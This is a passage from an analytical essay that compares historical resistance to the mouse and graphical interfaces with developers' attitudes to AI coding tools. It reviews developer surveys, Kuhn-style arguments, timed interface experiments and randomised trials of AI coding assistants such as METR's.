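None of these samples represents all programmers. *Google DORA Research* (Crouse, 2025) reports that DORA's respondents included product managers and security staff. Stack Overflow's survey is voluntary, and the company recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, a problem that Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. The direction of the resulting bias isn't obvious. Stack Overflow found that 64% of people visit the site less for simple questions now that AI answers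 them, so the heaviest users of AI may be the least likely to see the survey.

Stack Overflow also changed its question about trust. It reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but most of that increase probably comes from the new wording. In 2025 people rated the accuracy of AI tools on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 they picked the statement that fitted them best, and Stack Overflow counted "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" as trust. A developer could be counted as distrusting AI in 2025 and trusting it in 2026 without having changed their opinion. Only 6.6% said in 2026 that they trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

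In 2026, 62% of respondents were favourable towards AI tools and about 22% unfavourable. So the premise that programmers dismiss AI is false for most of them, at least among those who answer surveys. But distrust is common even among people who use the tools all the time. Of those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day, but mostly for writing code in areas they know (67%) and debugging (61%). Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on. This looks like a judgement about where mistakes are easy to catch, which is very different from refusing to use a mouse.

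Magid came to favour the mouse after trying it. Reactions among people who try AI are more mixed. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of developers using AI rose by 17 points, but the share with a favourable view fell from 72% to 60%, and it had barely recovered a year later. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) cites 2025 data in which 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, but that may only mean that people who trust a tool use it more. In 2025 the most common frustration, which 66% reported, was with answers that were "almost right, but not quite", a fault that people have to use AI to discover.

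Some recent surveys are much more positive. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, invited 4,000 Microsoft developers in August 2026 to say what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. In 45% of the 331 answers analysed, developers described familiar work that now went faster. In 37%, they described work that had been out of reach, such as a back-end programmer building the visible part of a website. In another 12%, they described new work that exists because of AI, mainly directing agents and checking their output. When asked how much AI helped them get work done, 89% answered "a lot" or "quite a bit", and nobody answered "not at all".

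That last figure doesn't reliably show how many developers find AI useful. Only 8.9% of those invited replied, the question was optional and mostly interests people with something to report, and their employer sells AI coding tools. The answers are better evidence of what developers find AI useful for. Choudhuri and colleagues also warn that developers can be wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

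Reported time savings have fallen in at least one survey. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved a great deal over that year, so they are unlikely to have become so much less useful. Developers may have started to count the time they spend correcting AI's work, the earlier estimates may have been too high, or different people may have replied. Any of these is a reason to treat such estimates as opinion.

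### Experienced developers hold back only slightly

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey has the clearest figures by experience. The table adds up its "yes", "favourable", "trust" and "distrust" answers for each group.

| | Learning to code | 1–5 years' work | 5–10 years | 10 or more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools daily | 40% | 56% | 53% | 47% |
| Use them at all | 73% | 85% | 83% | 78% |
| Favourable | 53% | 63% | 63% | 60% |
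| Unfavourable | 26% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Trust their accuracy | 37% | 34% | 33% | 31% |
| Distrust it | 44% | 43% | 46% | 47% |

Among professional developers, the most experienced use AI less and distrust it more, but the differences are small. The share who use it daily is eight percentage points lower than among the newest professionals, and the share with a favourable opinion is three points lower. People still learning to code, who have no career to defend, have the worst opinion of AI of any group.

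A smaller Stack Overflow survey of almost 900 people in February 2026, designed with OpenAI, found the same order. Daily use of AI at work was 68% among early-career developers, 59% among mid-career developers and 56% among experienced developers. The early-career group had also reported 56% in 2025, so if the two samples are comparable, experienced developers were less than a year behind. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), based on a survey of 7,258 web developers, similarly reports that those who rely on AI for more of their code tend to have fewer years of experience.

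Another survey found the opposite when it sorted people by rank. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), based on more than 900 subscribers to a newsletter for engineers, found that "staff+" engineers, those ranked above senior engineer, were the biggest users of AI agents. TianPan.co's *Staff+ engineers lead AI adoption at 63.5%*, a forum post about the same survey, adds that directors and senior engineering leaders used Claude Code at twice the rate of junior engineers. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 2026 impact report* (2026), which covers over 400 companies, found that rank made almost no difference to the time saved. Junior engineers saved 4.9 hours a week and staff+ engineers 4.8, though staff+ engineers had saved slightly more in the previous quarter.

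These findings don't necessarily conflict. Many people with ten years' experience never reach staff rank, and those who do spend much of their time specifying and reviewing other people's work, which is close to what using an agent requires. Subscribers to a newsletter about engineering trends are also more likely than most to try new tools. The kind of job may matter more than the number of years. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a spring 2026 survey in which architects (who design how whole systems fit together) and students both worried more than average about the accuracy and security of agents, though they are near opposite ends of the experience scale. Engineering managers worried less than average.

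The few extra points of distrust among experienced developers could have several causes. They may notice more mistakes, do harder and riskier work, or dislike seeing a skill they spent years acquiring lose value. In 2025, 18% of them said they didn't use AI for complex tasks or didn't know how well it handled them, against 12% of early-career developers. That difference fits all three explanations, and a survey of trust alone can't separate them. To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether the faults experienced developers complain about are real.

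### Resistance as a paradigm shift

John Allsopp, who writes for the conference organiser Web Directions, thinks the explanation lies in how experts respond to any revolution in their field. *The Structure of Engineering Revolutions* (Allsopp, 2026) applies the ideas of Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* made "paradigm shift" a common phrase. For Kuhn, a paradigm is the set of assumptions and methods that a field takes for granted. Scientists explain away or set aside results that don't fit it, which Kuhn called anomalies, until there are too many and a new paradigm replaces the old one. The most accomplished people resist longest, because their expertise depends on the old assumptions. Allsopp also quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it.

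In software, Allsopp says, the old paradigm is that people write code for other people to read, and review each other's work. GitHub Copilot fitted into it easily, as "spicy autocomplete", and pasting code from ChatGPT was clumsy enough to ignore. Then developers began to ship products that AI had mostly written. For Allsopp, the anomaly that the old paradigm can't absorb is programmer Geoff Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum technique", a short command-line script that gives an agent the same instructions over and over, along with its previous output, until the software passes its tests. Nobody reviews the code. By the old paradigm's standards this shouldn't produce working software, but Allsopp says it does. He puts the cost at about $10 an hour, compared with about $150 for a developer.

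His essay is more respectful than most uses of argument (a). He doesn't name the engineers he quotes or question their good faith, and he describes the old methods as solutions to real problems. He is also right that expertise can blind people. Someone who has spent twenty years learning to write readable code may be slow to ask whether code still needs to be readable when an agent maintains it.

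But this account can explain away any criticism. If an experienced engineer says that AI-written code is full of security holes, then on this account she is defending a paradigm. If she gives examples, she is fixing on details because she can't see the larger change, and if she later changes her mind, the shift has reached her too. Nothing she could say, even if true, would count against the theory. Explaining why someone believes something doesn't show whether it is true. Allsopp's enthusiasm could be explained just as easily by the AI engineering conference that Web Directions is holding in Sydney in December 2026, and that wouldn't refute him either.

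One of Allsopp's examples shows the difficulty. He compares early AI tools to an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's physics couldn't explain, and mentions in passing that astronomers had explained such oddities before, as with Uranus. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers assumed Newton was right, looked for another planet pulling on it, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for a planet they called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. The astronomers took the same approach both times, but it worked only for Uranus. Kuhn thought this stubbornness was useful, because scientists who gave up their methods at every anomaly would never find out which anomalies mattered.

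Allsopp's account is easier to test as a prediction about who resists, and it does rather badly. If people resist AI to protect their expertise, resistance should grow with expertise. Among working developers it grows slightly with years of experience, but learners are the most negative of all. Ten years in a job is a crude measure of accomplishment, and averages may miss the few eminent engineers Allsopp has in mind. But staff+ rank is a better measure, and in the Pragmatic Engineer's survey those engineers were ahead of everyone else.

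Planck's remark fits developers' use of AI even less well. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked whether "vibe coding", which it defined as generating software from prompts to a language model, was part of people's professional work. Between 14% and 16% said yes in every age group from 18 to 64. The share of developers using agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller one in April 2026. That is too fast for one generation to have replaced another, so many developers must have changed their minds, presumably because the tools got better.

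Developers who have not changed their minds may be wrong, but showing that takes evidence about their particular claims. Huntley's loop, for example, stops when the software passes its tests, so a sceptic can reasonably predict that the software will fail wherever nobody thought to write a test, and that people will struggle to change it a year later. Someone could check both predictions without knowing the sceptic's age or career.

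## Timed experiments on graphical interfaces and command lines

Experienced users who disliked the mouse often said that typing was faster. Researchers started timing people on both kinds of interface soon after the Macintosh came out. They mostly timed beginners, so their results are more useful for judging how the graphical interface affected new users than for judging whether experts were faster when typing.

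### Beginners on a Macintosh and an IBM PC

Margono and Shneiderman's 1987 paper *A Study of File Manipulation by Novices Using Commands vs. Direct Manipulation* compared the Macintosh with the IBM PC, whose operating system, MS-DOS, took typed commands. The 30 participants had never used either machine, and most had never used a computer. They learned to create, copy, rename and erase a file on both machines. To copy a file, they typed "copy first.txt second.txt" on the PC, while on the Macintosh they clicked on the file's icon and chose "Duplicate" from a menu. They practised twice with an instruction sheet and then did all four tasks from memory.

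| Average per person | IBM PC | Macintosh |
|---|---|---|
| First practice, with instructions | 9.37 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Second practice, with instructions | 5.1 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Test, from memory | 5.77 minutes | 4.80 minutes |
| Errors in the test | 2.03 | 0.80 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 3.80 | 5.37 |

The difference in errors is a more reliable result than the difference in test times. If the machines were equal, a gap in errors that large would turn up by chance less than one time in a hundred. The gap in test times would turn up one time in ten, which most researchers would consider weak evidence.

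The practice times suggest that typing commands took hardly any longer than pointing, and that people were slower on the PC than on the Macintosh mainly because they had trouble remembering what to type. By the second practice, with the instructions in front of them, they were only about 18 seconds slower on the PC, but once they had to work from memory, they were almost a minute slower. More than half had difficulty recalling how to create a file on the PC, and others forgot punctuation or left out part of a command. The mouse caused problems too, and five people struggled with it throughout. Still, the results are decent support for the main claim about the GUI, that it spares people from memorising commands. They also suggest that the advantage should shrink for people who have used the commands many times.

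Margono and Shneiderman had a stake in the result, because Shneiderman had been arguing since 1983 for "direct manipulation", his term for interfaces in which people act on visible objects instead of describing what they want done. But they didn't extend their conclusion to experts, who, they wrote, "often prefer and may work more rapidly with command language strategies".

The choice of jobs also favoured the Macintosh, since each involved a single file. The Macintosh made it easier to rename one file, but users had to rename files one by one. An MS-DOS user who knew the command could rename every file of one type at once, so the PC would have been much faster for 200 files.

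### Seven interfaces and 76 users

Two years earlier, Whiteside, Jones and colleagues (1985) had come to a different conclusion in *User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces*. They tested 76 people, from beginners to experienced users, on seven interfaces that used typed commands, menus or icons. The systems differed a great deal in usability, but performance and preference were related to how carefully a system was designed, not to its style of interface. They concluded that "new interface technology did not solve old human factors problems." In all three styles, people got lost and had trouble with unclear feedback, awkward forms and poor help.

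The two experiments are easier to reconcile than they look. Margono and Shneiderman compared one graphical system with one command line, so they couldn't separate the effect of icons from the other differences between the machines. For example, MS-DOS didn't list the files after a command, so people had to request the list to see whether the command had worked. A command line could have printed that list automatically. Some of the apparent advantage of pointing may therefore have come from showing people the results of their actions.

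Whiteside and colleagues tested more systems, but their seven systems were split among three styles, with only two or three of each. Differences between individual products could easily hide a modest benefit from icons, however many people took part. Their result is evidence against the idea that a graphical interface is better whatever its design, but it is much weaker evidence that icons make no difference.

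They also found no necessary trade-off between ease of learning and ease of use. Some systems are both hard to learn and slow to use. The finding challenges defenders of the command line, who often argue that it has to be hard to learn in order to be fast later on.

### Experts who already knew their system

An experiment published in 1992 did include experts. The researchers gave 20 set tasks to 24 people. Twelve used a graphical desktop with a mouse, and twelve used an older interface with text menus and function keys. Each group had six beginners, who received an hour and a half of instruction, and six experts. The experts on the graphical desktop had used it for about 3,700 hours on average, or roughly two working years, and the experts on the text menus had used theirs for about 7,500 hours.

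The graphical desktop was faster for both beginners and experts. Its experts took 51% less time than the experts on text menus, even though they had half as much experience. This counts against the view that a graphical interface only helps beginners. However, the advantage varied in size with the task, and only twelve experts took part. They had also learned their systems before the experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

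The bigger limitation is that the older interface used text menus rather than a command line. Menu users work through one list of options after another, while someone who knows a command can type it straight away. The experiment shows that experts were slow with text menus, but it did not test the typed commands that programmers defended.

A comparison of word processors found that experienced users worked at the same speed with or without a graphical interface. Participants did the same editing task in one of three versions of WordPerfect: version 5.1, which people mostly ran from the keyboard on a text screen, the Windows version, or the Macintosh version. WordPerfect 5.1 had pull-down menus by then, but very few of its users opened them, and the great majority pressed function keys. Windows users moved text with menus or on-screen buttons. Each group had found an efficient way to work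 with the version it had. A fast WordPerfect 5.1 typist would have been right to doubt that Windows would speed up this task, and after switching would have had to relearn a good deal just to get back to the same speed.

Companies deciding what to buy in those years got most of their information from sellers. In 1990 the consulting firm Temple, Barker and Sloane reported that people with graphical interfaces worked faster and more accurately, and felt less frustrated. Microsoft, which released Windows 3.0 that year, and the computer maker Zenith Data Systems paid for the study. The results could still be true, but Microsoft would have had little reason to publicise a study that found the opposite.

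Butler Cox's *Workstation Networks* (1991), a report for managers of corporate computing, also promised "measurable" gains in productivity. It drew on more than 100 interviews with suppliers, and on workshops and interviews with organisations that used the systems. But it warned that experienced or intensive users might find some procedures "tedious and long-winded", and advised designers to give these users shortcuts. Software companies had already started to respond to some of these complaints by adding toolbars, rows of buttons for the most-used commands.

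Baber, Hoyes and Stanton (1993), in *Comparison of GUIs and CUIs*, noted that surprisingly little research existed on whether graphical interfaces were better than text ones, and that the findings often conflicted. Graphical software already had a sizeable share of the market, so buyers evidently hadn't waited for proof that it made skilled people faster. Many probably cared more about how quickly new staff could learn it.

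### The argument over felt speed

Bruce Tognazzini, an interface specialist at Apple who signed his columns "Tog", thought people couldn't judge their own speed. If he was right, what experts say about their speed is worth little. In a column for Apple's outside developers, Tog (1989) wrote that the company had spent $50 million on research into its interface. As quoted in Coding Horror's *Revisiting "Keyboard vs. The Mouse, pt 1"*, he reported that people in Apple's tests kept saying the keyboard was faster, but they were faster with the mouse whenever Apple timed them.

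He was comparing choosing a Macintosh command from a menu with the mouse and pressing a keyboard shortcut such as Command-P. Neither method involved typing commands like "copy first.txt second.txt", although people have since used his argument as evidence about the command line.

Tog attributed the illusion to attention. He said that reaching for the mouse and deciding which keys to press each take about two seconds, but people notice the time spent reaching because it is boring and forget the time spent deciding because it is absorbing. He called this forgetting "amnesia". He also argued that mouse users can keep thinking about their document during the delay. He made an exception for cutting, copying and pasting, where one hand can press the keys while the other moves the mouse.

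PC Magazine had already compared the two machines in 1985 and concluded that menus seemed slower than typed commands, but it timed only the computers, not the people using them. Margono and Shneiderman, who described the test, added that the slowness was often a subjective impression, perhaps because people notice time passing when a menu leaves them idle.

Several developers wrote in to argue. Neil Ticktin of Truin Software said that he and many of his clients typed 75 to 125 words a minute, and that taking a hand off the keyboard to make one word bold slowed them down more than using any shortcut. Tog answered that the experimental evidence was against him, without describing an experiment. Nolan Larsen of WordPerfect rejected the claim that the mouse was always faster, but he gave an example of people badly misjudging speed. Users of a small text editor had complained that its screen redrew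 too slowly when they scrolled sideways. Its developers switched to a method that took longer but looked smoother, and users thought it was far faster.

Three years later, Tog (1992) finally described a test, in reply to Peter Deutsch, a programmer at Sunsoft who was sure he could position the cursor faster with the keyboard than with the mouse. Tog had typed a paragraph and replaced every "e" with a vertical bar, and participants had to change the bars back. They took an average of 99.43 seconds with the cursor keys and 50.22 seconds with the mouse, though every participant thought the cursor keys had been much faster.

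If the account is accurate, people misjudged which method was faster, as well as the size of the difference. That is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, and whether they can judge it has come up again with AI coding tools. But Tog didn't report how many people took part, how experienced they were or how long the paragraph was. The task was also strange, because anyone who knew the program would have used its search-and-replace command and finished in seconds.

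A programmer made these objections in a later reply and pointed out that the studies behind the $50 million claim had never been published in enough detail to check. He then timed himself on a few tasks.

| Job | Keyboard | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one character throughout a text | 1.26 seconds | 5.39 seconds |
| Select a block of text already on the screen | 1.8 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Scroll down four pages | 0.49 seconds | 0.57 seconds |

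These are single attempts by one person, and he didn't claim that they proved much. He was used to the keyboard and did the mouse jobs in an unfamiliar editor. Still, the attempts show how easily someone could pick a job to get either result. He also asked other people, mostly programmers, to guess which would be faster for particular jobs. They were usually right, and they had no strong opinion on scrolling, where the times were almost equal. His informal poll suggests that people who use computers all day may judge their own speed better than the people Apple tested in the 1980s.

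### About ten uses of each command

In 1989, Tog asked for "one properly-conducted test report" showing that shortcuts could match menus. Remington, Yuen and Pashler (2016) supplied one in *With practice, keyboard shortcuts become faster than menu selection*. Many people believed that graphical interfaces suit beginners and that typed input overtakes them with practice, but Remington and colleagues could find no detailed study of when that happens.

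In the first experiment, people responded as quickly as they could to words from a list of 20. One group clicked on the matching item in a drop-down menu, and the other pressed a key combination assigned to it. The menu was faster at first, but the keys were faster after about 200 responses, or roughly ten per word. In a second experiment, people who had trained on the keys could then choose either method, and all but one stayed with the keys.

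This may explain most of the disagreement. The beginners who used the Macintosh and the PC had done each job only about three times on each machine when the test ended. If Apple also tested people who hardly knew the shortcuts, the mouse could well have been faster every time. Ticktin, who had been pressing the same keys for years, could also have been right.

The figure of ten uses won't apply everywhere, since the lists were short and the keys were simpler than most typed commands. But it gives a rough idea of who would benefit from learning the keys. Someone who prints twice a day would reach ten uses in a week, while someone who merges a mailing list once a month would need ten months and would probably forget the keys in between. It can make sense for the same person to use the keyboard for one job and the menu for another, as many people do.

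### Whether the experts were wrong about their own work

None of these researchers compared long-time command-line users with long-time graphical users on the work that programmers do. The experts on text menus would probably have gained from a graphical interface. Experienced WordPerfect users gained nothing, at least on the task they were given, and Remington's participants ended up faster with the keys. Programmers in 1984 who said they worked faster by typing commands may have been wrong, but nobody had shown that they were.

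A proper test would take people with no experience, assign them at random to one interface or the other, and time them on real work after a year or two. That would be expensive, and the software would probably have changed before the test ended. Comparing people who are already experts is cheaper, but those who chose the command line may already have been unusually quick or patient. Their jobs may also have suited the command line, which would make it look better than it would be for other people.

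The experts had much weaker evidence when they generalised from themselves to everyone else. An expert who has typed commands for ten years no longer notices the effort of remembering them, but that effort slowed the beginners down. Companies could make the opposite mistake by using hour-long tests to choose a system that staff would use all day for years. Butler Cox thought easier interfaces mattered most in systems that people used only occasionally, and the timings support this.

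Short trials also underestimate a new tool when the user is an expert in the old one. If Remington's participants had stopped after 100 responses, they would have concluded, correctly, that the keys were still slower for them. An experienced typist who tried a mouse for an afternoon in 1984 was in much the same position, as is a programmer in the first week with an AI tool.

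## Timed experiments on AI coding tools

Researchers have timed programmers with and without AI since 2022. The best of these studies are randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who may use the tool, or on which tasks. Without randomisation, a difference in speed could mean that faster programmers had adopted the tool first. Newer tools have replaced most of those in the trials, so a trial's date matters almost as much as its result.

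### Copilot as autocomplete

The first trial took place in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript that passed twelve tests. They gave 45 of them Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. The other 50 could use anything else, including web searches. In each group, 35 people finished. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%.

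That is a large effect, but the confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%. The task also suited Copilot, which had learned from public code that probably included many simple web servers. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of Copilot on ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer between September 2022 and December 2023. Each company gave randomly selected developers access before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 6% and 46%.

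Attitudes changed quickly during the Microsoft trial. In the first two weeks, only 8.5% of the developers who were offered Copilot signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. By April the developers without access had heard about AI coding tools and wanted to use one, and Microsoft ended the trial early.

The number of pull requests is an awkward measure of output, because a developer with AI might split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues think the size of pull requests stays fairly stable within a company. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some field trials found no significant change in merged pull requests, while another found a significant rise.

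Two more company trials found that AI saved time. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96 Google developers did a realistic C++ task 21% faster on average with AI, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for skill and familiarity with the task. At ANZ Bank, about 100 people solved short Python problems 42% faster with AI. Less proficient programmers gained most at the bank, while senior developers gained most at Google.

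These percentages are all out of date because they describe code completion and early chat tools, not coding agents. As late as May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* stated that every productivity study it reviewed had examined completion or chat. That slightly overstates the case, since some programmers in the best-known trial of 2025 used an agent for part of their work.

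### METR's 2025 trial

The testing organisation METR studied how AI affected experts working on their own code. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, calls this the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers.

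Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections a reviewer asked for. Because they had defined the jobs before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

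The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
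| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

Forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, but the developers misjudged the difference AI would make.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on work they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five, including the size of the projects and the developers' unwritten knowledge, which the AI lacked. They warned that 16 people were too few to tell these explanations apart. They also thought AI might well speed up someone working on a small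 new project or on unfamiliar code.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so they may have needed more practice, as Remington's participants did with keyboard shortcuts. But those who had used it were slowed down by about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. This makes inexperience a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out learning that takes longer.

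### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had by then become common. METR (2026) reported these estimates beside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
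| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means the work took less time, so the estimate for the original group moved from a slowdown of about a fifth to a speed-up of about a fifth. However, both of the later intervals include zero, so either group could have gained nothing or even lost a little time. *Vibe Coding* describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", apparently because of a misread minus sign.

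METR thinks that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

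A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only six tasks. Those take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, so the measured saving is about 8%.

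The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. If others did too, the 19% estimate of the slowdown is somewhat too high.

Agents also made it harder to count the hours spent on each task. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, so it isn't clear which task that time belongs to.

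These developers were turning down paid work, which shows that they valued AI, but the refusals don't prove that it saves time. People can value a tool because it makes work easier, and some developers in the first trial said that AI took less effort. Experts who refused to give up typed commands were also expressing a preference, which is not a measurement of speed.

METR has suggested running shorter, more intensive experiments, setting the tasks, and assigning each person to work either always with AI or always without it. A much larger trial in August 2026 did all three. Bennett and colleagues (*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, 2026) assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company to three groups for a day of programming. One group had no AI, one had Copilot with the weaker Claude Haiku, and one could also use the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus. The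 company had already removed everyone's AI tools, so nobody could choose to keep theirs.

Each participant received one set of tasks as exact specifications and another as transcripts of interviews in which a non-technical colleague explained what they wanted. Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would help less with the interview tasks, because somebody has to work out the requirements first. The trial's public registry entry lists no results yet. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt from the specification alone, so the trial covers fairly difficult work and can't show how much time AI saves on jobs it can already do by itself.

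### Maintaining and understanding the code

In late 2024, Borg and colleagues tested whether programmers who finish sooner with AI leave more work for whoever changes the code next. The study had 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. In the first phase, people added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. New participants then extended one of the finished programs, assigned at random, without using AI. They took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the program they received had been written with AI.

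This is mildly reassuring about AI assistants of that period. But the second group made only one change to a small application, which is very different from maintaining a program that agents have altered hundreds of times. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their results predate coding agents.

Other trials have looked at what the programmer learns. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had not used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people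 spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to it. These results went against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which supported the research and sells coding tools.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who left all the coding to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Those who had it generate code and then worked to understand the code took 24 minutes and scored 86%. However, only 26 people had the assistant, and they chose how to use it, so the high scorers may have been keener to learn.

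The assistant in that trial was a chatbot running GPT-4o, already an old model. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*, though with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They asked 54 computing students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

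The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on twelve questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a given line changed. In a second task, all the students had to extend their program with only the limited chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from a more complete program. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This last comparison is less reliable because the quality of the first program was not randomly assigned.

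One result bears on argument (c), the comparison between programmers and weavers. With the limited chatbot, students who knew more about web programming produced better games. With the agent, their knowledge made no clear difference to the game, though it still predicted how well they understood the code. It would have been hard to tell a skilled student from a novice by the game alone. The power loom did much the same to the weaver's skill, but software differs from cloth because someone has to understand the code when a customer asks for a change.

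### Two opposite mistakes about speed

People in Tog's story underrated the mouse. They thought the cursor keys were much faster, but they took half as long with the mouse. Peng's freelancers also underrated their new tool, guessing that Copilot had given them a 35% gain. METR's developers overrated theirs, since they thought AI had cut their time by a fifth when it had increased it by about that much. People can misjudge their speed with a new tool in either direction, so an enthusiast who says that sceptics can't feel the benefit of AI can cite an experiment, and so can a sceptic who says that enthusiasts only imagine it.

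Tog's explanation of the mistake doesn't fit AI very well. He believed people notice boring seconds and forget absorbing ones. Waiting for an AI to answer is boring, so by his reasoning the tool should have felt slower than it was.

A more likely explanation is that people report what they expected, since using the tool made little difference to their estimates in either trial. Peng and colleagues asked the same question of the programmers who had worked without Copilot and had only watched a one-minute video about it, and their average guess was also 35%. METR's developers expected a time saving of 24%, and after about 15 tasks each they lowered their estimate only to 20%.

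Balepur's students, however, correctly said that they understood less when they used the agent. They could notice that they didn't know what a function did. But to judge how much time AI saved, a programmer has to guess how long the task would have taken without it, because hardly anyone does a task twice to find out. The time savings that developers report in surveys depend on the same guess.

### How quickly the results go out of date

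The Macintosh that Margono and Shneiderman tested worked in much the same way for years, so their results on how beginners used icons were still useful in 1990. An AI coding tool, however, may change before its trial has finished. The participant who wrote about METR's first trial couldn't remember whether they had used agents at the start, and found that later models could do far more with less guidance. They could believe that AI had slowed them down in the early months, but found it much harder to believe by the time the results came out.

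METR's 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about experts using Cursor and Claude on code they knew well in the first half of 2025, but it isn't evidence that AI slows programmers down in December 2026. Results about understanding may hold for longer, because a stronger agent will build a better game but give the student even less reason to read the code.

Programmers also change over time. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) watched four programmers of industrial robots on two days, eight weeks apart. Each day, the programmers did half their tasks with an agent and half without. The agent made them no more productive, except on a task that needed a lot of repetitive code. Their results with the agent were better on the second day, and experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. But Fares and Herbold had reconfigured the agent between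 the two days, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from learning. This is a case study of four people, but it supports the researchers' advice to follow programmers for longer than a day.

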